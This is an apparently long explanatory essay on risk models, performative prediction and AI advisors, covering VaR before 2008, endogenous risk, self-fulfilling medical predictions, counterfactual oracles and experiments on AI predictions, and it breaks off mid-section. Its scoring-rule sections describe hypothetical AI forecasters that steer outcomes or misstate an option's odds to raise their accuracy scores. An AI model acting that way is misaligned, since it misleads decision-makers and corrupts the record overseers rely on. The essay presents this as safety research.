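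In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs told the Financial Times that his bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If prices followed the normal distribution, even a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations would happen only about once in the age of the universe, so it's much more likely that the model was wrong. When Haldane estimated VaR for British banks from their share returns, including crisis data raised the figures by almost 60% on average. He also estimated that an insurer using Golden Decade data in mid-2007 would have charged about 90% too little for protection against share prices falling by more than half.

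Banks had stress tests for this reason. In a stress test, a bank chooses a bad scenario and works out what it would lose, without having to say how likely the scenario is. But someone still has to decide how bad the scenario should be. Britain's regulator required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years shock. The worst result for economic growth in the 25 years before 2007 was −1.4%, whereas the average once-in-25-years result over the full record was −3.8%. A bank that looked only at those 25 years could have followed the rule and prepared for a recession less than half as deep as the full record suggested.

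People are prone to this mistake without any model. Psychologists have found that the longer ago something happened, the less likely people think it is to happen again, and that below some level they treat the probability as zero. Haldane calls the result "disaster myopia". A banker in 2006 who had never heard of VaR would also have been looking back on ten good years. In Haldane's account, the models added a need for large amounts of frequent data, which the recent past could supply, and an impression of precision. That seems to me to describe the risk correctly, but it doesn't show how much worse the models were than unaided bankers.

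### Other banks as a missing variable

A longer record would have corrected some of these figures, but overseers could not tell from past prices what banks would do when they all responded to the same measure at once. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use the title term for shocks that arise and grow within the financial system. They compare it to the wobble of London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that opened in June 2000 and soon had to close for more than 18 months. Pedestrians push slightly sideways with each step, and in a crowd walking at random these pushes should cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone shifted their balance at the same moment, which moved it further and made them shift again. In later tests, the sway grew only slightly with up to 156 people on the bridge, but sharply with ten more.

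The engineers had treated each person's steps as independent of everyone else's. Danielsson and Shin argue that risk managers make the same mistake when they treat a market like roulette, where the bets don't affect the result. In a crisis, a market is more like poker, where each player's bets affect what the others do.

VaR limits can set off this kind of feedback. Suppose a bank has $10 million of equity, the owners' money that absorbs its losses, and must keep its VaR within that amount. If VaR is 5% of assets, the bank can hold $200 million. If a bad week raises VaR to 10% of assets, it can hold only $100 million and must sell half its assets. Selling is prudent for a single bank, but if many banks own similar assets and follow the same rule, they all sell together. Prices then fall and fluctuate more, which raises VaR again.

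The price falls also reduce equity. If prices drop 2% before the bank sells, it loses $4 million on its $200 million of assets. With $6 million of equity left and measured risk at 10%, it can hold only $60 million of assets. When measured risk drifts down from 5% to 4% in a quiet period, a bank with $10 million of equity can expand its assets to $250 million.

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, write this rule as assets ÷ capital = 1 ÷ VaR, with VaR measured per dollar of assets. They build a mathematical model of a market around it. The banks in the model do not mind risk, but the rule makes them sell in a downturn as if they had become afraid of it. While they have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks and make prices less volatile. As their capital runs down, their sales make prices more volatile, and otherwise unrelated securities begin to fall together.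 Measured risk is therefore lowest while banks are building up the positions they will later have to sell.

The model shows that VaR limits alone can produce such a spiral, since Danielsson and colleagues deliberately excluded other causes. It does not measure how much VaR limits contributed to any real crisis, because they chose its parameters to give roughly realistic results and did not estimate them from data. The historical cases are suggestive but also involve other rules. For example, Danielsson and Shin report that before the 1987 crash, portfolio insurance formulas called for about $12 billion of sales over three days, of which funds had made only about $4 billion. The remaining sales had still not been made when the market opened on the Monday of the crash, and no single fund's model would have shown the total.

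Some overseers understood the danger well before 2007, even though the standard models left it out. The Economist described the VaR feedback loop in October 2000. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British authorities suspended a solvency test for life insurers for several weeks in response to the market disruption. The people who noticed the danger were looking at the whole market, whereas a manager reading one bank's VaR saw no figure that depended on what other banks owned.

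### When traders check one another

Comparing a model with other people's should reveal some of what it leaves out. Beunza and Stark (2012), in *From dissonance to resonance*, studied traders who made this comparison every day. The researchers visited the trading room of a large investment bank more than sixty times between 1999 and 2003, and focused on a desk that bet on whether announced company mergers would go through.

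Suppose a company's shares trade at $20 and a buyer offers $30. If the merger succeeds, the shares will be worth $30, and if it fails they will probably return to $20. A price of $28 in the meantime implies about an 80% chance of success, since (28 − 20) ÷ (30 − 20) = 0.8. The traders made their own estimate from a database of past mergers and compared it with the one implied by the price. A large difference suggested that the traders had missed an obstacle their rivals knew about.

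In March 2003, the desk was considering a merger between two education companies, Career Education and Whitman. The traders thought it was likely to succeed, but the price implied more doubt. "Are we missing something?" the senior trader asked. They searched local news and found no problems, then telephoned a broker, who told them that hardly any professional rivals were trading the shares. The price was therefore weak evidence of what other experts thought, and the traders bought more. The merger went through that July. In this case, comparing models widened the traders' search to possibilities outside their own database.

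The same desk had lost $6 million in 2001 on a merger between General Electric and Honeywell. American authorities had approved it, and European regulators had never blocked a merger that Washington allowed. This time the European Commission objected. Honeywell's shares fell by more than 10%, and merger traders across Wall Street lost more than $2.8 billion. The manager of the trading room told Beunza and Stark that "everyone's database lacked a field, and the field was 'European regulatory denial'". Because rival firms had left out the same possibility, the market price had matched the desk's estimate. The manager had taken this as confirmation and encouraged the senior trader to raise the bet from four million to six million.

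Agreement is good evidence only if people make their mistakes independently. If five firms each have a 10% chance of overlooking an obstacle, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five overlook it is one in 100,000. If they all rely on databases with the same missing field, that chance can be as high as 10%. A trader who sees that four rivals agree with him can't tell from the price whether the firms' errors are independent.

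Business newspapers published a burst of articles about European opposition in late February 2001, more than three months before the losses, but the price barely reacted. Beunza and Stark infer that the traders' models were missing the risk. The traders may instead have read the articles and judged, reasonably given the precedents, that Europe would follow the United States. The researchers reconstructed the episode from interviews and records without observing it, and people who have lost money may prefer to blame a database rather than their own judgment. The manager's explanation for raising the bet is more informative because it doesn't excuse him.

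Not everyone shared the error. A New York hedge fund, Atticus Global, bet against the merger and made a 10% return. Its strategy was to bet against mergers when other traders were most confident, so it did not need to know what they had overlooked. Financial models also varied more than the story of the missing field suggests. At a symposium recorded in Columbia Business School's *The Quantitative Revolution and the Crisis* (2009), the investment strategist Adam Parker described examining the share-picking models of 30 firms. Firms that considered the same factors could still get different results, because they combined those factors differently or used data from different periods. But that variety would not help if all 30 firms left out the same factor.

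### Did anyone want to look?

A simpler explanation for much of this is that bank staff had little to gain from looking for disasters. Before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, held seminars with banks about their stress tests. According to Haldane, when officials asked why the scenarios were so mild, one banker replied that nobody had any incentive to show management a severe one. The banker reasoned that in a shock that bad, staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

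If that is the whole explanation, people used the risk models as an excuse to ignore what they already suspected, and the models did not restrict what anyone foresaw. UBS's own review offers some support for this, finding that pay gave employees "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term", as Lanka Business Online reported.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, however, found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely to earn bigger bonuses, or that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. The people who built up the super senior holdings seem to have believed that the bank was well protected, and they bought more in the second quarter of 2007. This is evidence against deliberate misconduct, but incentives could still have had a subtler effect. Someone who is paid for this year's profit may never order the analysis that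 would reveal a risk, and so remain unaware of it.

The merger traders are a better test because they made money by spotting obstacles their rivals had missed, and they had a routine for doing it. They still lost money on General Electric and Honeywell. A missing field can explain that loss more easily than bad incentives can. Bad incentives better explain the case of the banker at the seminar, who could describe a severe shock but did not want to calculate its effects.

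At UBS the two causes probably reinforced each other. A report that showed almost no risk made it easy to justify asking no further questions, and people with profits at stake had little reason to doubt it. The available evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed, but it suggests that better information would not have been enough, since analysts at the bank were already publishing warnings about subprime mortgages.

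Lockwood (2015), in *Predicting the unpredictable*, asks why banks and regulators went on using VaR after it had failed so publicly. She argues that VaR gave banks authority by presenting the future as something experts could calculate, and banks as the responsible experts who calculated it. She says this made other responses to uncertainty "less thinkable", including some better suited to devastating losses that nobody can foresee. This narrowing would differ from UBS's because the missing possibility would be another way of managing risk, such as limiting how much a bank may own regardless of what its models show.

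VaR's survival has more ordinary explanations. It reduces very different positions to one number, lets managers compare desks, and was already part of international rules by 2007. Officials also thought of alternatives soon after the crisis. In the same speech, Haldane proposed that the authorities design severe scenarios themselves and rerun them to include each bank's reaction to the others. Still, Lockwood's argument fits one of the main reforms fairly well, because regulators replaced VaR with another statistic.

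### Expected shortfall and shared AI models

In 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall in its rules for the capital that banks hold against market losses. Expected shortfall at 97.5% is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The two figures are nearly identical for losses that follow a normal distribution, but they differ when rare losses are very large. The position with a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million has a 99% VaR of zero but a 97.5% expected shortfall of $20 million, so the risk now appears in the report.

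That fixes the cut-off, but the new measure still depends on estimated probabilities. If an analyst trusts a AAA rating and puts the chance of the loss at 0.01% instead of 0.5%, the 99% expected shortfall drops from $50 million to $1 million. A position that staff leave out because they consider it hedged adds nothing to either measure. Expected shortfall is also harder to check against experience because it depends on the size of rare losses. The Basel rules still require banks to test their models by counting the days when losses exceed VaR.

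Financial authorities have since begun to worry about similar problems with AI. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that common weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It also considered whether AI trading systems might take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, the feedback that Danielsson and Shin described. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers and found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring it.

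Both bodies were warning about what could happen, and neither reported a crisis caused by shared AI models. Banks could face one of the same problems as the merger traders, because a bank that checks its AI system's risk assessment against a competitor's gains little if both systems run on the same underlying model. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specifically for AI-driven market shocks. Such tests could reveal shared weaknesses if the people designing the scenarios do not rely on the same models for ideas.

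## How can a forecast look accurate because people acted on it?

An overseer can test an AI advisor much as banks test a value-at-risk model, by recording its forecasts and comparing them with what happened. This works for a forecast of tomorrow's rain, but it works less well when people act on a forecast and change the result. Chicago's options traders probably changed market prices in this way when they traded on prices calculated from a formula.

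In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast published with authority would change the activity it described, and would therefore be invalid. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued in reply that a forecast can be correct even when people respond to it (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*). Suppose a newspaper forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and voters respond to the forecast. On a graph of the result against the forecast, both running from 0 to 100%, a curve with no jumps must somewhere meet the diagonal line on which the two are equal. A newspaper that publishes the forecast at that point will be right, even though publishing it changed some votes.

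### Learning and steering

Performative prediction is the machine-learning theory of predictions that change the distribution of the outcomes they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded the field with *Performative Prediction* (2020). In one of their examples, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

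Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a distribution map, written D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's settings, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once people use the model with those settings. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on a case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use brings about:

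PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

Because θ appears twice in this formula, there are two ways to reduce the risk. A developer can fit the existing data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or deploy a model that changes the data into something easier to predict, which they call steering. The theory also has two definitions of a good model:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it brings about. In symbols, θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] when Z is drawn from D(θ_PS).
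- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. In symbols, θ_PO minimises PR(θ), so each rival faces the data that its own use would bring about.

Suppose an advisor forecasts a festival's attendance, and hotels and bus companies prepare for that number, which makes it easier for people to come. If the forecast is θ thousand, attendance averages 10 + 0.5θ thousand. The first forecast is zero, and 10,000 people come. The organisers retrain the advisor on that result, so it forecasts 10,000 for the next festival, and 15,000 come. If they keep retraining it this way, attendance rises to 17,500, then 18,750, and so on towards 20,000.

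A forecast of 20,000 is right on average, and retraining no longer changes it. Attendance would average only 10,000 if the forecast were zero, but the organisers might conclude that the festival naturally draws 20,000 people. They could not discover this mistake from later results, because a festival that drew 20,000 whatever the forecast would produce the same record. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

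Organisers can estimate the forecast's effect on attendance from the early results. Attendance rose by 5,000 when the forecast rose by 10,000, so if nothing else changed, every two people added to the forecast drew about one more attendee. Organisers who keep only the current version's record lose this evidence.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a single stable model under three conditions:

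- The loss function must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ.
- It must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the settings.
- People's response must be limited. If the settings change by one unit, the distribution of outcomes may shift by at most ε, and ε must be less than γ/β.

Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For the festival, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves each time, from 20 to 10 to 5. If attendance averaged 10 + 1.5θ instead, the forecasts would be 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing.

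If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app could have a similar problem if it sent every driver down whichever road was empty the day before.

For the festival, the stable forecast is also the optimal one, because the forecast changes average attendance but not how widely attendance varies. The two differ when a forecast also affects how predictable the outcome is. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their formulas also fit a simple lending example. Suppose 70% of one group of borrowers would repay if the forecast were an uninformative 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the actual repayment rate by 0.2 points. A second group is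 the mirror image, with 30% repaying at a forecast of 50%. The stable forecast for the first group is 75%, and 75% of them then repay. The optimal forecast is 83%, although only 77% then repay. The higher forecast is less accurate, but it makes repayment predictable enough that the average squared error still falls, from 0.188 to 0.183.

The stable and optimal models are close together when people respond only weakly to forecasts and the loss function is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that in general they can be far apart. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that they are also verified in very different ways. A developer can check that a model is stable by collecting data while people use it and seeing whether retraining changes it. To check that it is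 optimal, the developer has to know what data would have resulted from using every rival model.

Most of the methods in the survey therefore depend on how much the developer knows about the distribution map. A developer who can simulate people's responses can train a model without deploying it. Otherwise, the developer has to deploy models and observe how people respond. The basic theory assumes that people respond to a given model in the same way whenever it is deployed, although later versions allow responses to depend on what happened before.

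Another common test is calibration, which means that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if people's responses are unknown in advance and change abruptly. This answers Morgenstern more fully than the 1954 proofs, which showed only that such forecasts exist.

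Perdomo also proves that calibrated forecasts can be useless. For example, suppose depositors empty a bank if the forecast chance of a run is above 50%, and stay calm if it is below. At exactly 50% they are undecided, and half the banks have a run. An advisor that gives every bank a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish the banks that have a run from those that don't. A forecast of 0% for every bank would also have been perfectly calibrated, and there would have been no runs.

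### Forecasts that nobody tests

A forecast can also look accurate without changing any outcome, if it determines which outcomes people observe. Say an advisor labels option A safe and option B dangerous. A hundred overseers choose A, and nothing goes wrong. The advisor now has 100 correct forecasts about A, but nobody has tested its 100 forecasts about B, so its record would be the same if B were the safer option.

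The 100 results would be equally likely whether B failed 1% or 50% of the time, so on their own they give no reason to revise an estimate of B's risk. They are indirect evidence about B only if the forecasts for both options rely on the same parts of the model. If the reservoir official's advisor uses one rainfall model to judge two release schedules, success with the first schedule is some reason to trust the model's rainfall figures for the second, but it is not evidence of whether an embankment that only the second would strain will hold.

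Lenders face this problem in practice. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on performative prediction, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out that a lender who relies on a model may later have data only on the loans it approved. An applicant whom the lender wrongly rejects never gets the chance to repay, so the mistake never appears in the data for the next version of the model, and retraining can't correct it. Unlike the festival organisers, who could measure the forecast's influence from their early results, the lender has no earlier data showing what rejected applicants would have done.

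### Accurate medical predictions that harm patients

Doctors use prediction models to estimate, for example, a patient's chance of surviving six months. Hospitals generally adopt one because a validation study found it accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) argues that this accuracy is not evidence that using the model helps patients.

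In their main example, which is hypothetical, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. A model trained on the centre's records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit and continues treating those who don't.

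The figures below are invented to fit this story.

| Tumour | Model's forecast of six-month survival | Survival when everyone had radiotherapy | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% (still treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% (no longer treated) |

Of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more now die within six months. Yet the model seems to have improved on a standard measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. If half of all patients have fast-growing tumours, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between these patients and the rest.

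A calibration check would detect a change, since the model forecast 40% survival and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treated everyone as before, or their changes in treatment had no effect. Poor calibration after deployment can therefore suggest that using the model changed patients' outcomes, but it does not show whether they did better or worse.

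Retraining the model, the usual remedy for poor calibration, would make the harm harder to see. If the centre retrains it on the new records, the forecast for fast-growing tumours drops to 20%, which is now correct and looks like an even better reason to withhold treatment. The retrained model is performatively stable. New records also provide no evidence against it, because patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy.

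Acting on a forecast can also make it look less accurate. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer of those patients have heart attacks and the model that predicted the risk looks less accurate. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it while it was helping doctors save lives.

No one knows how often real models do this kind of harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used mathematics and simulations, not patient data, and their simple setting had one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a previous policy of treating either everyone or no one. But harm appeared in their simulations without extreme treatment effects, and doctors do sometimes treat patients with a poor outlook less aggressively. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to prevent overtreatment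 of such patients, though this doesn't show that using the score does harm.

They argue that the best test is a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which clinicians get access to the model, then compare outcomes for patients whose clinicians had access with outcomes for those whose clinicians did not. They found that guidance from American and European medicines regulators focused mostly on monitoring predictive performance.

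### What a score for accuracy rewards

The medical centre wanted accurate forecasts and did not mean to make them come true. But an advisor that chooses forecasts to maximise its accuracy score has an incentive to influence outcomes.

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points according to the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters can expect the most points by reporting what they believe. The quadratic rule, for instance, awards twice the probability given to whatever happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance of a bank run at 10% can expect 0.82 points, and one who correctly puts it at 50% can expect 0.50. Forecasters earn more for predictable events, but this doesn't matter as long as they can't make events more predictable.

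Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens when the forecaster can. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The real probability then becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each produce exactly the probability of a bank run that they state. The quadratic rule gives an expected 0.82 points for both 10% and 90%, so it gives no advantage to the forecast that would probably avoid a run. A forecast of 100% raises the real chance of a run to 94.6% and earns a higher expected score of 0.892. An AI that maximised this score would announce that a run was certain, although a forecast of 10% would have been exactly right.

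Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a more general result. Under fairly mild assumptions, and leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty or impossibility, the forecast with the highest expected score almost never equals the probability it brings about. The size of the error depends on how strongly the world responds to the forecast. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10. For events with two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, but its penalty for a given mistake then varies enormously from one probability to another. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

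An advisor that compares options can also raise its accuracy score by misdescribing one of them so that nobody takes it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker has two options, which succeed 50% and 25% of the time. The advisor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports honestly on both, the decision-maker picks the better option and the advisor's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better option succeeds only 20% of the time and reports honestly on the other, the decision-maker picks the other and the expected score rises to −0.56. The false forecast halves the chance of success, but it never appears in the advisor's accuracy record because nobody tried the option it was about.

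Real AI advisors may not have such incentives. Ordinary training fits a model to past outcomes and doesn't reward it for outcomes that a different forecast might have produced. Oesterheld and colleagues show that methods that hold outcomes fixed while improving the forecast lead to forecasts that match, or nearly match, the outcomes they help bring about. These methods don't favour forecasts that make outcomes more predictable.

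Hudson describes several ways that steering could arise anyway. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or might begin to steer when people move it from historical data to a setting where its forecasts affect outcomes. Selection between models could also produce steering, and this seems the most likely route for an ordinary institution. If a hospital tries five advisors and keeps the one with the best record, it may be choosing the one that did most to make patients' outcomes predictable, even if no advisor planned to do so. The evidence for all of this is still theoretical or comes from toy environments.

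The decision-maker could occasionally choose at random, so that any forecast might be tested, but this sometimes means taking an option that looks terrible. Hudson instead proposes scoring two or more advisors against each other. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. Steering the decision towards a predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so neither advisor gains from it. The main proofs assume that every advisor knows the true probabilities. Two advisors that omit the same variable would tie, just as the merger traders' databases agreed with one another about General Electric and Honeywell.

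### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Another approach is to reward forecasts only when they can't influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a counterfactual oracle, where an oracle is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. It works as follows:

1. The oracle produces an answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it.
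3. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle's reward is I_E × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if not. The best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected value of F if nobody reads the forecast. The oracle gains nothing by persuading readers, because its reward is zero whenever someone reads the forecast.

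Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once people read it.

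Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual forecast like this describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads it knows the assumption behind it is false. This is a serious problem for an investor who needs to know what the company will actually earn, but it matters much less for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask about future risks, they want forecasts that prevent themselves from coming true. The reservoir official would want to know the embankment will probably fail if nobody acts, even if that forecast turns out wrong because she acts on it.

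Heitzig suggests giving a range instead of a single number. For simple questions about probabilities, and under a mild assumption about how people respond, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would approach. If the festival's numbers were percentages and giving no forecast had the same effect as forecasting zero, the answer would be "10% to 20%". An overseer could then see how much of the outcome depended on the forecast itself, which they could not see from 20% alone. A fixed rule determines the range, so the oracle cannot choose among several self-fulfilling answers.

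The counterfactual oracle's main drawback is that it needs many questions, because it learns only from those whose answers are erased. If 1% of answers are erased, 500 training examples require about 50,000 questions. Rare events require even more. If each storm has a 3% chance of causing a breach, an oracle for the reservoir would be scored on a breach about once in 3,300 storms. The official would also have to decide without the oracle's help during every erasure. She couldn't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might then predict the effects of the second one's answer.

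The design also doesn't help with options that nobody tries. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure happens. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the AI's planning model. No real answer has to stay hidden, but users have to trust the model's prediction of what would happen without a forecast.

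In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to remove the incentive through training instead. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and training never rewards it for the effects of its deployed forecasts. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions about the training process and how rare dangerous predictors are. Their result does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, such as overlooking the embankment.

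### Reading an accuracy record

A good record is straightforward evidence of forecasting skill when people can't affect the outcome or didn't act on the forecasts. An institution can make sure nobody acts on an advisor's forecasts by storing them for several months before showing them to anyone, which amounts to one long erasure. This would test whether the advisor can predict what happens under existing practice. It wouldn't test whether decisions improve once people start using the advisor, as the radiotherapy example shows.

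Once people act on forecasts, a good record shows only that the forecasts matched what happened afterwards. A bad record is equally ambiguous, because a warning looks mistaken if it led people to prevent the harm it predicted. To interpret either record, an overseer needs to know what people did in response and what would have happened otherwise. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, note that nobody can observe the world without the model once it is in use. They recommend comparing the model's effects with the organisation's existing practice, which means documenting that practice before the model changes it. With a simple before-and-after comparison, an overseer can still mistake other changes for the model's effects, which is why van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a randomised trial.

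Even a perfect record covers only the quantities the advisor forecasts. If the embankment failed, that would not count as a forecasting error, because the reservoir official's tool never gave a probability of failure.

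## Do people consider fewer outcomes when an AI advises them?

An AI advisor's omissions matter less if its users still think of other possibilities themselves. Two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether they do, but they measured very different things, and neither quite measured the outcome range. In one, the mere presence of an AI prediction appeared to make people disregard half of the possible outcomes. In the other, people with a chatbot and plenty of time covered more than twice as many kinds of consideration as people without one.

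### Choosing after an AI has predicted the choice

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) turned a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox into a task with real money. A participant can take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A contains $1. An AI system has supposedly predicted the choice already. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted "only Box B" and nothing if it predicted "both boxes". The participant chooses without knowing the prediction, and the choice can't change what is in Box B.

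| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only Box B, whatever the AI predicted. But someone who believes the AI can predict their choice may reason that if they take both boxes, the AI will have foreseen it and Box B will be empty. That person compares only the two outcomes in which the prediction is right, $3 for taking only Box B and $1 for taking both, and so takes only Box B. Naito and Shirado call this narrowing, because the person seems to have stopped considering the other two outcomes.

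In the first study, 41% of 100 people left the dollar behind when they thought an AI had filled Box B, compared with 26% of another 100 when a random picker wheel decided what went into the box. A study of 601 people found a larger gap, with 42–45% leaving the dollar when an AI filled the box and about 15% when a random generator did. Some of these participants first chatted with an AI that asked about their purchases and attitude to risk, then told them it knew what they would do next. The chat made no significant difference.

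Pooling the two studies gives an odds ratio of 3.39 for leaving the dollar (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the first study, the odds of leaving the dollar were 41 to 59 with the AI and 26 to 74 with the wheel, a ratio of about 2. In the larger study, the ratio was above 4. If 15.3% of people would leave the dollar anyway, an odds ratio of 3.39 raises that share to about 38%, which is less than 3.39 times as many people.

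The effect also appears when the prediction comes from a human expert. In a further study, 303 people read three invented scenarios. In one, a job-seeker's preferred employer has already decided whether to make an offer, based on a prediction of whether candidates would interview elsewhere. An equally attractive company then invites the job-seeker to an interview. Declining can't change the first employer's decision, so the job-seeker would only lose an opportunity. Across the three scenarios, people gave up the extra opportunity in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human expert had.

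In another study, 201 people played the box game for five rounds and saw the result each time. For half of them the AI always predicted "only Box B", and for the rest it always predicted "both boxes". Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although it never changed its predictions. The rise came from the group whose AI always predicted "both boxes". Box B was empty in every round for this group, so anyone who took only Box B got nothing, and many learned to take the certain dollar. This explanation is simpler than Naito and Shirado's, who describe the rise as a self-fulfilling prophecy, like the festival forecast that drew the crowd it predicted. By the last round, 30.6% of the "both boxes" group still took only Box B, twice the share in the earlier study with a random generator, but people in that study had chosen only once.

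Naito and Shirado inferred from participants' choices that they considered fewer outcomes, but did not ask them to list the outcomes they had in mind. The researchers' own model gives some reason to doubt this inference. If the AI is right with probability p, someone who treats their choice as evidence of the prediction expects 3p dollars from Box B alone and 4 − 3p from both boxes, so Box B alone is better only if p is above two-thirds. Participants in the 601-person study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, below that threshold, and those who left the dollar did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took it.

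Some people who left the dollar probably had other reasons. People who liked taking risks were more likely to leave it. Some participants wrote that they had tried to do the opposite of what the AI predicted, which means they were thinking about the outcomes they had supposedly ignored.

The task also differs from advice in a more basic way, because the predictions were about the participants' own choices, while the reservoir official's advisor forecasts the river. Naito and Shirado's results apply more directly to systems that predict what their users will do. They show that people may give up something valuable because they believe such a system exists, but not that a forecast of one consequence makes people less likely to think of others.

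### A chatbot that supplied the categories

A more direct approach is to have people write down what they considered. Kanis and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, studied 348 people who had held jobs involving business strategy. Each watched two pitch videos from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. One was for Vitaloop, a water-filter bottle that raised the money it sought and reached shops, and the other was for Tidee, a charging and storage product that failed. Participants listed each startup's pros and cons from an investor's point of view, then picked the one they expected to do better. Some had help from a GPT-4o chatbot, and some had only three minutes per startup, including the video.

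The researchers sorted every point into one of ten categories, such as costs, market size and value to the customer. Breadth is the number of categories a participant used, added up over both startups, so the maximum is 20. Depth is the average number of points per category.

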